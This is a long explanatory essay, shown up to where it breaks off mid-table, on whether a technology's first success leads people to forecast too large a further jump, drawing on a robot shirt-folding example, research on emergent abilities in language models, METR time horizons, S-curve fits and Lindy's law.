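# Why the first appearance of a capability seems to promise a much larger jump, and how this affects forecasts

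## What the claim says

A first success is the first time a system or technology does something that none could do before, however unreliably. Suppose a robot in a university laboratory becomes the first to fold a shirt. The shirt lies flat on a table, the fold takes six minutes, and the robot failed on its previous nineteen tries. Someone who watches a video of the fold then expects a much larger advance, in which robots do all the household laundry within two or three years, from fetching and sorting it to washing it, folding it and putting it away.

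The claim is that people often reason as this viewer does, and that they are wrong to. Psychologists have no established name for the pattern, and no published experiment appears to test it directly, so it is a hypothesis. If it is correct, people over-extrapolate, which means they forecast more change to come than the evidence supports. Much of the research on how people extend trends has found the opposite error, under-extrapolation.

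### Three assertions in one

The claim has three parts: the first step looks larger than it is, people take that step as evidence that a larger one will follow, and this inference is a mistake. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The error can be in perception alone. A viewer sees a video of a robot folding one shirt cleanly and guesses that it succeeds most of the time, when it actually succeeds one time in twenty. He has overrated the robot, but he may still regard the video as a stunt and expect no further progress. A researcher could check for this error by showing people the video, asking how many of the next hundred shirts the robot would fold, and comparing their answers with the number it does fold.

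The first step can also look too large because people underestimate the whole task. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on why impressive AI results have not added up to more, uses driving as an example. Once engineers had a car that drove under ordinary conditions, they ran into emergency responders cordoning off an area. Solving part of the problem revealed more of it. With the robot, the rest might include a shirt at the bottom of a basket with one sleeve inside out, which nobody had thought about while no robot could fold anything. The essay relies on examples and does not measure what onlookers believe, so it explains how people could overrate a first step but not how often they do.

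People can make this inference without overrating the current capability. The engineer who built the robot knows that it succeeds one time in twenty, and she may still forecast a tenfold improvement. To test whether a first success affects forecasts differently from ordinary progress, an experimenter could tell one group that a robot's success rate rose from 0 to 5 per cent in a year and another that it rose from 40 to 45 per cent, then ask both to forecast the following year's rate. If the first group expected a larger further gain, the departure from zero would be the likely reason. If both groups expected the same gain, people would be extending a trend, and it would matter very little that the success was the first.

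Even a clear difference between those groups would not show that the inference is a mistake, because the engineer may be right. If the robot failed nineteen times with a gripper that slipped and succeeded as soon as she fitted a new one, it is sensible to forecast eighteen successful folds in twenty by next month. Showing that the inference is generally a mistake would require scoring many forecasts made soon after first successes. A single miss proves little, since a person who gave laundry robots a 30 per cent chance of arriving by some date thought they probably would not arrive by then.

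Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives an example of such scoring. In 2016 Katja Grace asked AI experts when machines would reach various milestones, and the article compares the dates to which they gave a 50 per cent chance with what happened. The experts had put six milestones too early and six too late. They also gave 90 per cent ranges, and only one of these was wrong. They had been confident that AI would by then have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. More early dates than late ones would have been a sign of over-extrapolation, but the split was even. However, the comparison does not single out forecasts made just after a first success, so it reflects the experts' general accuracy and bears only loosely on the claim.

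### What a forecast should be measured against

Calling a forecast mistaken requires comparing it with a rational standard, which is the forecast that the available evidence and base rates justify. For the robot, this is what a well-informed person would expect on the day of the first fold, whatever happens afterwards. A viewer who expects laundry robots in three years may turn out to be right by luck, even though the evidence didn't justify that forecast.

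A base rate is how often an outcome occurs among comparable cases. Here, the comparable cases are household tasks that a laboratory robot had managed once, and the outcome is that robots did the task reliably in people's homes five years later. If that were true of two tasks in forty, the viewer should start near 5 per cent and adjust only as far as the details of this robot warrant.

The economist Robin Hanson makes an argument of this kind about automation in general. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he recalls being caught up in an earlier wave of optimism about AI, and writes that he has since learned of similar booms every few decades for centuries, each with loud predictions that machines would soon put everyone out of work. Given that record, a new boom is weak evidence of a transformation. The argument's weakness is that it depends on which past cases are comparable. Someone who thinks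 present-day AI differs in kind from earlier machinery will count different cases and get a different rate, and the record can't show which count is right.

Psychologists have also described several shortcuts that could pull a forecast away from the standard:

- Anchoring is starting an estimate from a salient number and adjusting too little from it. If the laboratory's press release mentions "a thousand shirts a day", the viewer may halve the figure, feel cautious, and still be far too high.
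- Availability is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The viewer can picture the one successful fold, because the laboratory filmed it and posted it, and has never seen the nineteen failures.
- Representativeness is judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar type or pattern. A machine with two arms that smooths a collar looks like a housekeeper, so the viewer credits it with the rest of what housekeepers do.

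Each of these shortcuts can make people forecast either too much change or too little. *We're already living in a sci-fi world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes people anchoring on the present and judging a future less likely the more it differs from today, which it calls the "implausibility heuristic". A viewer who anchors on a world where nobody owns a laundry robot will forecast too little change. Evidence that people anchor therefore supports the claim only if it also shows what they anchor on.

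### Lovelace's remark of 1843

Part of the claim is much older than electronic computers. In August 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that existed only as a design. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace's English translation appeared in 1843, with extensive Notes that she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage.

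In Note G, Lovelace warns against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine could do. She writes that people who take up a new subject often first overrate what they find "already interesting or remarkable". Then, by a natural reaction, they "undervalue the true state of the case" when they discover that their notions had gone too far.

Her remark is narrower than it may look. She says people overrate what is *already* remarkable, which concerns perception, not the expectation of a larger second step. Nobody had built the engine, so there had been no first success either. She offers the remark as a general observation, without cases, but she does say that the same people err first in one direction and later in the other. If she is right about that, a survey taken in the week of the first fold and one taken two years later could support opposite conclusions about human judgement. A little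 further on in the same Note, she asks whether the engine could follow mathematical analysis in its whole extent, and answers that only an actual engine and experience of its results could settle this to everyone's satisfaction.

Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay against the idea that computers think, opens by quoting Lovelace's warning and describes how an onlooker gets from a single feat to a much larger conclusion. The onlooker doubts that a computer can do some particular thing and is surprised when it does. An enthusiast then tells him that, because he was wrong about the feat, he must concede that computers can think. Halpern's main example is chess, where many people took the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov as proof of a powerful mind.

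Halpern also reports something close to Lovelace's second phase. People often call new software AI when it first appears, then call it an ordinary application once the novelty has worn off. His account of surprise does not depend on his far more contested view that no computer thinks at all.

### From one feat to "ten"

Recent writers come closer to the full claim. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area often assume the field is that much further along towards general AI. She connects this with what Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Hubert Dreyfus called the first step fallacy, which is treating limited early success as a sign that the final goal will be reached. The Bullshit Machines, a website critical of the hype around large language models (the programs behind chatbots), applies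 the same label to the idea that surprisingly large recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable in the near future. A claim of inevitability is rather easy to refute. A forecaster who thinks greater progress is 60 per cent likely has not committed that fallacy, and it is harder to judge whether 60 per cent is too high.

The wording "zero to one, therefore ten" has no traceable author, but a similar dispute took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks.) The dispute was about early scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. One participant granted that getting above 0 per cent was interesting, but could not see how anyone would draw a trendline from it towards AGI. Someone replied that OpenAI's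 o1 model had scored 0.8 per cent and its o3 model 4 per cent about a year later, or roughly two doublings. They conceded that forecasting from so few points was a "cursed endeavor", but said that anyone who insisted on it could not rule out growth that fast or faster. The thread also includes a joke that going from 0.0 to 4.0 is, by some accounts, infinite growth.

A growth factor is hard to calculate from a first success. Suppose a robot tries to fold a hundred shirts each year, and that it folded none last year and one this year. A straight-line forecast for next year is two shirts. Someone who thinks capability multiplies by a constant factor has to divide this year's figure by last year's, and one divided by zero is undefined. Last year's true success rate was probably not exactly zero, though, only too low to show up in a hundred tries. If it was 1 in 1,000, the factor is ten and next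 year's forecast is ten shirts. If it was 1 in 200, the factor is two and the forecast is two shirts. The chance of a hundred straight failures is $(1-p)^{100}$, where $p$ is the success rate, which is about 0.90 in the first case and 0.61 in the second. Since a year of failures is likely in both cases, it is weak evidence for one rate over the other. The forecast of ten shirts therefore depends on an assumption about last year's success rate.

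The claim also needs a unit for "ten". In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, but he still doesn't see the economic growth and job losses he would expect from the second. Similarly, one person watching the shirt-folding video might forecast that the robot will soon fold ten shirts out of twenty, while another might forecast that it will replace laundry staff, and one forecast could be wrong even if the other is right.

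In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts of AI progress with OpenAI's data on real research work in the company. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of benchmark tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, and other forecasters have extended its trend. Naam finds that, at 80 per cent success, the length of task in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly between June and October than the extended trends implied. One reason he gives is that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. A few months of data from one company are weak support for a general rule, and Naam himself says that the forecasters he criticises have in many cases been stunningly accurate. His comparison does show that a forecast can be accurate for benchmark tasks but wrong about real work.

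### The rival claim

People may also expect too little after a first success. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that scores on ARC-AGI-1, the older version of the ARC benchmark, rose from 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024, and many people concluded that meaningful progress would take years. The best score then jumped from 5 to 87.5 per cent. Someone who had predicted 80 per cent from the first small rise would have seemed foolish but been roughly right. This is a single case, told because it was surprising, with no count of how many people had expected slow progress, but the claim still has to allow for it.

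One explanation is that people predict AI's future from what it can already do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* criticises this method, which it says economists often prefer. In its example from 2012, Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the way to human-level ability their field had come in the past twenty years, then extended their answers and got a century or longer. An answer of "a tenth of the way", for instance, implies another 180 years. This assumes that the remaining nine tenths will go at the same pace, which would be wrong if a new method suddenly let machines do tasks none could do before.

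Forecasters can also expect a trend to level off too soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how official forecasters of solar power expected, year after year, that the recent surge was about to flatten, while installations kept growing. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor in each period, can also make forecasts too low.

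*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) attributes the two opposite errors to two failures of imagination. Some forecasters cannot think of a path to a technology and conclude that none exists. In 1920, for example, a *New York Times* editorial declared spaceflight impossible on the grounds that a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against. Other forecasters fail to think of the obstacles that could delay a technology. The same person can make both errors in one forecast. Someone who watches the shirt video may expect a robot to do all the laundry within three years because they haven't considered inside-out sleeves. They may also guess that next year's robot will fold a flat shirt one time in three, when a better training method is about to raise that to ninety-nine in a hundred.

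## What a first success really shows

We can call the viewer's forecasts mistaken only after working out which forecasts the first fold justified. That depends on how much the robot improved and how much that improvement should raise the chance of something much larger.

### One fold in fifty tries

Suppose the laboratory's robot tries to fold fifty shirts a year, and that it folded none last year and one this year. We still can't calculate a growth factor, because that would mean dividing by zero. Even the difference between the two years is doubtful, because the robot may have had a low success rate last year and folded none by chance.

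The usual upper limit, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is the success rate at which fifty straight failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving $(1-p)^{50} = 0.05$ gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50}$, or about 5.8 per cent. Last year's robot could have had a true success rate anywhere up to that limit, which is well above this year's score of 2 per cent.

So the robot may not have improved at all. If it succeeded once in a hundred attempts and its true success rate never changed, the success was as likely to come in the first fifty attempts as in the last fifty. Had it come in the first fifty, the laboratory would have posted its video a year earlier and then recorded no further successes.

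A success after a longer record of failure would be good evidence of real progress. If similar robots had failed at 10,000 shirts, the upper bound on their success rate would be about 0.03 per cent, and a robot with that rate would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of folding at least one of its next fifty shirts. The viewer therefore needs to know how many failures came before the video, which the video doesn't show.

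The same problem affects tests of language models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo define a test's resolution as one divided by the number of items. A model whose success rate is below that will usually score zero. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models many more arithmetic problems than earlier researchers had, and every model scored above chance, including small ones that had seemed unable to do the sums.

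Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates much further below the threshold. They had each model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times, and divided successes by attempts to get its success rate. Small models had rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, yet the rates rose steadily as the models grew. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), they used the smaller models' rates to predict how well it would write code, and missed by only 0.05 per cent. On some tasks, the improvement that an ordinary test would miss was speeding up.

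A first visible success can therefore come late in a long improvement, which makes it less of a break with the past than it looks. Forecasting further progress may still be reasonable, since a forecaster who could see the hidden part of the trend might have good reason to expect it to continue.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

Percentages can also mislead about the size of a step. An alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

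$$\text{log-odds} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log-odds, using natural logarithms, going from 1 to 10 per cent is a step of 2.40, from 10 to 50 per cent is 2.20, and from 90 to 99 per cent is again 2.40. In percentage points, these steps are 9, 40 and 9. The table follows an imaginary robot whose log-odds rise by 2.2 to 2.4 every year.

| Year | True success rate | Log-odds | Expected folds in fifty tries |
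|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | −9.21 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1% | −4.60 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10% | −2.20 | 5 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 25 |
| 6 | 90% | 2.20 | 45 |
| 7 | 99% | 4.60 | 49.5 |

Someone who counts only the folded shirts will probably count none for two or three years, then about five, then twenty-five, then forty-five. They will say the breakthrough came in year four, although the robot improved by about the same amount every year.

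This example counts against the claim that people expect too much after a first success. The first fold most likely comes in year three or four, and by year six the robot folds nine shirts in ten. A viewer who expected a far higher success rate within three years would have been right. But the example assumes steady progress in log-odds, which isn't guaranteed, and it leaves open whether each further step in reliability takes the same effort. The figures also cover only flat shirts on a table, so they don't support a forecast about shirts with inside-out sleeves.

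Log-odds can't usefully measure the step from zero to a first success either, because they run into the same problem as dividing by zero. If last year's true success rate was zero, its log-odds were minus infinity, so the first success was an infinitely large step.

### What "ten times as capable" would mean

Log-odds provide a unit for one task under fixed conditions. Capability in general has no such unit, and a phrase like "ten times as capable" needs both a unit and a true zero. Calendar years have a unit but no true zero. The gap between 1900 and 1950 equals the gap between 1950 and 2000, but the year 2000 was not twice as late as the year 1000, because the starting point is a convention. Exam marks lack even a consistent unit. Depending on which questions the examiner chose, a pupil may need a week to go from four right answers to six and a year to go from six to eight. Most AI benchmarks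 are like exams. A higher score usually means a better system, but equal gains in score need not be equal gains in ability.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so doubling has a clear meaning, since an hour is twice as long as thirty minutes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a doubling time of seven months and concludes that within six years AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable as today. The arithmetic is right, because six years holds about ten doublings, but the quantity that doubles is the length of the tasks, which is different from capability. An employer who pays by the hour may still care about exactly that length.

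Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how far the two come apart. METR's standard method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks to estimate the relationship, with a model of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

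where $p$ is the chance of success, $a$ is the system's ability, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $b$ is a positive constant and $f$ converts that time into difficulty. The standard method makes $f$ a straight line. They found that it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person twenty minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes four. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

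Their difficulty scale still has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, so it can be used to compare the sizes of two steps but not to show that one system is ten times as able as another. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the abilities themselves, suitably rescaled, the points almost coincided with the horizons from the straight-line method. The familiar chart may therefore be a fair picture of improving ability even where its axis, in minutes and hours, is misleading. They also warn that nobody knows the shape of $f$ for tasks longer than the present maximum of 30 hours, where it could turn flat again or become unusually steep.

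### Emergent abilities

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once a model's size or computing power crosses a threshold. It also presents the suddenness as contested. Three years earlier, Schaeffer and his co-authors had argued that most of the suddenness came from the choice of metric.

Their argument starts from arithmetic. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises evenly from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the score rises faster and faster, from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' existing answers to multiplication and addition problems by roughly how many digits were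 wrong, the sharp rise became a smooth one.

They also reviewed the emergent abilities reported by others on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92 per cent appeared under one of two metrics, both of which give full credit or none. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the general mechanism is that if a hidden score rises smoothly and a test records only whether it exceeds a fixed threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses that threshold.

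This is convincing for the arithmetic problems, but it doesn't settle what a forecaster should expect. Hu and colleagues object that a smoother metric doesn't explain the surge in the result people wanted. A laundry needs folded shirts, and knowing that last year's robot got the sleeves right and the collar wrong is useful only if it helps to predict when a robot will fold a whole shirt correctly. Hu and colleagues instead kept the strict pass mark and measured the success rate more finely.

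*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises two further objections. The first is that performance stayed discontinuous on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). The second is that the test for emergence is too strict. The test divides the whole range of scores by the typical gain between one model and the next. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get $85/10 = 8.5$, below the threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

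Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of its training text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, sets of exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed.

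Du and colleagues found the same turning point on the exam questions when they measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure with no pass mark. The Brier score, also continuous, moved before the threshold, but they argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the model was getting better at the task. If they are right, a forecaster watching those four tests had no early improvement to extrapolate from, however fine the measurement. But performance climbed after the threshold, and a forecaster could follow that. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures.

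*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of sudden jumps that fits neither side. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but this team trained hundreds, identical except for their random starting values. The models trained on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Some had learned to handle the longer sums and others had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Anyone who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump at the first size whose model happened to succeed.

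The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure, so the pass mark had not created them. Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they partly reset a small published language model 80 times and retrained it on exam questions. One group scored close to zero because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the level of guessing. No model below a certain size learned the long sums, but that minimum was well below the size at which most models learned them.

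If the laboratory in the shirt-folding example trained ten robots in the same way and only one learned to fold, the video will show that one. A second laboratory that trains one robot by the same method will most likely fail, but its failure will not show that the first result was a fraud. The useful numbers are how many of the first ten robots learned and how many of the next ten do.

### How far a surprise should raise the chance of more

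Suppose that when the project began, the engineer gave it a 10 per cent chance of ever folding a shirt and a 2 per cent chance of ever leading to a robot that does all the laundry. A robot that does all the laundry has to fold shirts, so the larger advance cannot happen without the smaller one. The chance of the larger one, given the smaller, is then

$$P(\text{ten} \mid \text{one}) = \frac{P(\text{ten})}{P(\text{one})} = \frac{0.02}{0.10} = 0.20$$

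When the robot folds its first shirt, the forecaster should raise her estimate that the project will produce a laundry robot from 2 per cent to 20. A tenfold increase after one shirt is not a bias here. If she goes to 50 per cent, only the 30 points above 20 are over-extrapolation, and if she goes only to 5 per cent, she has under-extrapolated. Even the correct forecast leaves an 80 per cent chance that the project never produces a laundry robot.

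The same video can justify a large or small increase, depending on how surprising the first step was. If she had given the fold an 80 per cent chance, the same division would give $0.02/0.80$, or 2.5 per cent, and she should barely change her mind.

The calculation divides one small number by another, so a small change in either can change the answer a lot. If a sensible forecast for the first fold had been 5 per cent instead of 10, the answer would be 40 per cent. Few people write such numbers down before a first success, and someone who estimates them afterwards can easily choose a pair that gives the answer they already favour.

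The engineer also learns how the robot succeeded, and the 20 per cent figure is right only for someone who knows nothing about that. The chance of a laundry robot should be higher if the robot used a gripper that can hold any cloth, and lower if it relied on a frame she had built to fit one particular shirt.

The larger capability also doesn't always require the first success. A company might build a laundry robot that steams everything and hangs it on rails instead of folding it. If such machines accounted for half of the engineer's original 2 per cent, only the other half belongs in the calculation, and the first fold supports a forecast of 10 per cent for a laundry robot that folds.

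### Whether and when

The 20 per cent is the chance that a laundry robot ever arrives. The chance that it arrives within three years cannot be higher, and may be far lower. If projects of this kind usually take fifteen years to get from a first fold to a finished product, the engineer could sensibly give a 20 per cent chance that the robot ever arrives and a 1 per cent chance that it arrives in the next three years.

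A first success can also change when a forecaster expects an outcome without changing whether she expects it. Suppose a colleague has always been certain that robots will do the laundry one day. She expected the first fold in 2036 and the finished robot fifteen years later, in 2051. The first fold comes in 2026 instead. If she still thinks fifteen years separate the two, she now expects the finished robot in 2041, ten years earlier than before but still fifteen years away. She might also shorten the fifteen years if she thinks that whatever brought the first fold forward will speed up the rest, but she would need separate evidence for that.

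The viewer who expects laundry robots in two or three years is predicting both that they will come and when. To correct him, we would need to know whether he is too sure that they will come or expects them too soon.

### Ten from one when there is no earlier forecast

Sometimes nobody has thought about a task before a machine does it. A forecaster can then fall back on a general assumption about how far advances tend to go. The simplest is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. *Fractal Scaling of Population Counts Over Time Spans* (2018) gives the chance that a quantity with this distribution stays below $x$ as $1-(A/x)^B$, where $A$ is its smallest possible value. Writing $\alpha$ for the exponent $B$, the chance that something which has reached one goes on to reach ten is

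$$P(X > 10 \mid X > 1) = 10^{-\alpha}$$

Let $X$ be the largest number of shirts per hour that these robots ever fold. If $\alpha$ is 1, robots that have reached one shirt per hour have a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching ten. The chance is 32 per cent if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 1 per cent if it is 2. The engineer's figure of 20 per cent corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.7.

This distribution is scale-free, meaning that only the ratio matters, so going from ten to a hundred is as likely as going from one to ten. Under this assumption the first step has no special significance, and anyone who expects more after a first rise from zero than after an equally large later gain is departing from that assumption.

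The forecast depends on the exponent $\alpha$, which should come from base rates. If one in ten comparable machines that reached one shirt an hour later reached ten, $\alpha$ is about 1. The method also needs a quantity with a true zero and real ratios, such as shirts per hour. General capability isn't such a quantity, so the formula doesn't apply to the claim that AI will become ten times as capable.

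### The argument over S-curves

Once a trend is under way, people usually disagree about when it will end. As people often point out when they see a rising chart, exponential growth can't last for ever and eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, which climbs quickly and then flattens out. This is only limited help in predicting when the trend will end, because the two curves look the same at the start. If an S-curve and an exponential begin together, the percentage by which the S-curve is lower always equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 2 per cent of the ceiling it is 2 per cent lower, a gap that measurement error easily hides. At the halfway point it is 50 per cent lower, but by then growth is already slowing.

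Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published. They suggest that progress could have looked exponential until then because overall capability is the product of a model's basic ability and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. In their account, reasoning took off as basic ability levelled out, so the product kept rising, but sustaining that growth would need another breakthrough.

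The sigmoid's squared error on the horizons was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives less weight to misses among the longest horizons, while squared error gives those misses the most weight. They also write that the data alone cannot rule out either shape, and that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

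Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, ranks this paper first in a list of sigmoids that people called too early, because of the next model released after the analysis. Solar power forecasts come second, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off come third. He accepts that real trends do flatten. Airspeed records, for example, rose through several generations of engine and have since stayed at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. But he objects to assuming that a trend will bend just when someone happens to be looking at it. One new model can discredit a particular fitted curve, and to that extent his criticism is right, but the more modest point that fifteen data points are consistent with several different futures still holds.

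### Lasting about as long again

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander defaults to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He gives the example of walking past a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. If it was 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour would mean that you had arrived, by an extraordinary coincidence, at the very end of the wait. With no other knowledge, the sensible median guess for the remaining wait is the time since the last eruption.

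He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within the next two years. This figure comes from the power law with an exponent of 1, which gives a seven-year-old trend a $7/9$ chance of reaching nine years, and so a $2/9$ chance of ending before then.

"About as long again" is ambiguous, however, because it can describe either the median or the mean remaining life. Alexander uses the median, so the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses the mean, and derives a power law from the assumption that expected remaining life is proportional to present age. If the mean remaining life equals the present age, the exponent is 2. The chance that the trend ends within two years then rises from 22 to about 40 per cent, and the chance that it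 lasts to ten times its present age falls from 10 to 1 per cent.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott generalized the geyser argument into a rule that if you come upon something at a random moment, the chance that its remaining duration is at least $Y$ times its present age is $1/(1+Y)$. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* raises a deeper objection to this argument. It argues that the rule holds only for someone who doesn't know the present age, and who therefore can't use the rule to predict anything. A second paper with the same title, from 2008, adds that once the age is known, the forecast depends on how common different durations are.

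Gott's rule would give a woman of 90 an even chance of reaching 180. About half of the people you might meet at a random moment of their lives will live as long again as they already have, but you know this woman's age and how long people live. Alexander restricts his rule to cases of true ignorance, which excludes her. Even in those cases, anyone who applies the rule to a trend of known age is assuming a particular spread of durations, and ignorance alone does not justify that assumption.

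In some records of real durations, age helps predict how much longer something will last, and in others it does not. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) finds that among even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and cattle, an old species is as likely to go extinct as a young one. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) finds that in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, newer knowledge is less likely to supersede a piece of knowledge the older that piece is. No comparable record exists to show which pattern AI trends follow.

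Lindy's law is least useful just after a first success, when the visible trend has only just begun. Suppose one of the robot's abilities doubles every seven months, so that a tenfold gain takes about 23 months. With an exponent of 1, a trend that is seven years old has a 78 per cent chance of lasting that much longer, while one that began with the video a month ago has a 4 per cent chance. But if the robot had been improving unseen for seven years before its first fold, the chance is 78 per cent, and nobody can tell whether it had been from a test that recorded only zeros.

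## How people generalise from one success to other tasks

After watching the robot fold flat shirts, the viewer expects it to get better at folding and also to fetch, sort and wash clothes, although the video shows none of these other tasks. He has inferred from one task that the robot can do similar ones. People make the same inference about one another all the time, usually with good reason.

### Performance and competence

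The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes this step in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) as generalising from performance to competence. Performance is what a system did on some occasion, and competence is the wider ability we would expect of a person who did the same. One of his examples is a program that labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. If a person tells you that, you can assume they know roughly how far a frisbee flies and that people don't eat them. The programs Brooks had in mind could produce the label without being able to answer such questions. Today's chatbots can usually do both, but in 2017 nobody could have predicted from a correct label when programs would gain the other abilities.

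When a person succeeds at one task, there is a sound basis for expecting them to do well at others. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People also make up for their weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who puts off work, gets a D halfway through the course and then tries twice as hard. It argues that AI models lack much of this ability to monitor and correct themselves, and that this is one reason human intuitions about how the models' behaviour carries over between tasks are "dramatically off the mark".

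How much a single result reveals about a person depends on how hard the task was. Suppose a family is hiring a housekeeper, and half of the applicants are skilled. A skilled applicant irons a pleated blouse properly half the time and folds a shirt neatly nine times in ten. An unskilled one irons the blouse properly one time in ten and folds the shirt neatly half the time. If an applicant irons the blouse properly, the chance that she is skilled rises from 50 per cent to $0.5/(0.5+0.1)$, or 83 per cent. If she instead folds the shirt neatly, it rises only to $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 64 per cent.

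| What the family sees | Chance that the applicant is skilled |
|---|---|
| Irons the blouse properly | 83% |
| Folds the shirt neatly | 64% |
| Spoils the blouse | 36% |
| Makes a mess of the shirt | 17% |

A success is better evidence of skill when the task is hard, and a failure is better evidence against it when the task is easy. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this way of judging people the Ability Model. It gives each person one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty. The chance of success, $p(\theta,\delta)$, rises with ability $\theta$ and falls with difficulty $\delta$. The ratio of a more able person's chance to a less able person's grows as tasks get harder. In the example, that ratio is 1.8 for the shirt and 5 for the blouse.

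Their hypothesis is that people apply the same model to machines and take the difficulty levels from human experience. They write the difficulty that an observer assumes a task has for an AI as

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

where $\delta^{H}$ is the task's difficulty for people, $\delta^{A}$ is its true difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. An observer with a $\lambda$ of 0 judges the machine on its own terms. One with a $\lambda$ of 1 treats it as a person, and will be badly wrong wherever the two difficulties differ.

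### Judging a machine by what people find hard

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82 per cent correctly, and did about as well on problems most people got wrong as on those nearly everyone got right.

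In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person, with neither group aware of the other. Each participant tried ten problems, then estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the other person had got each one right, and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | 85% | 30% |
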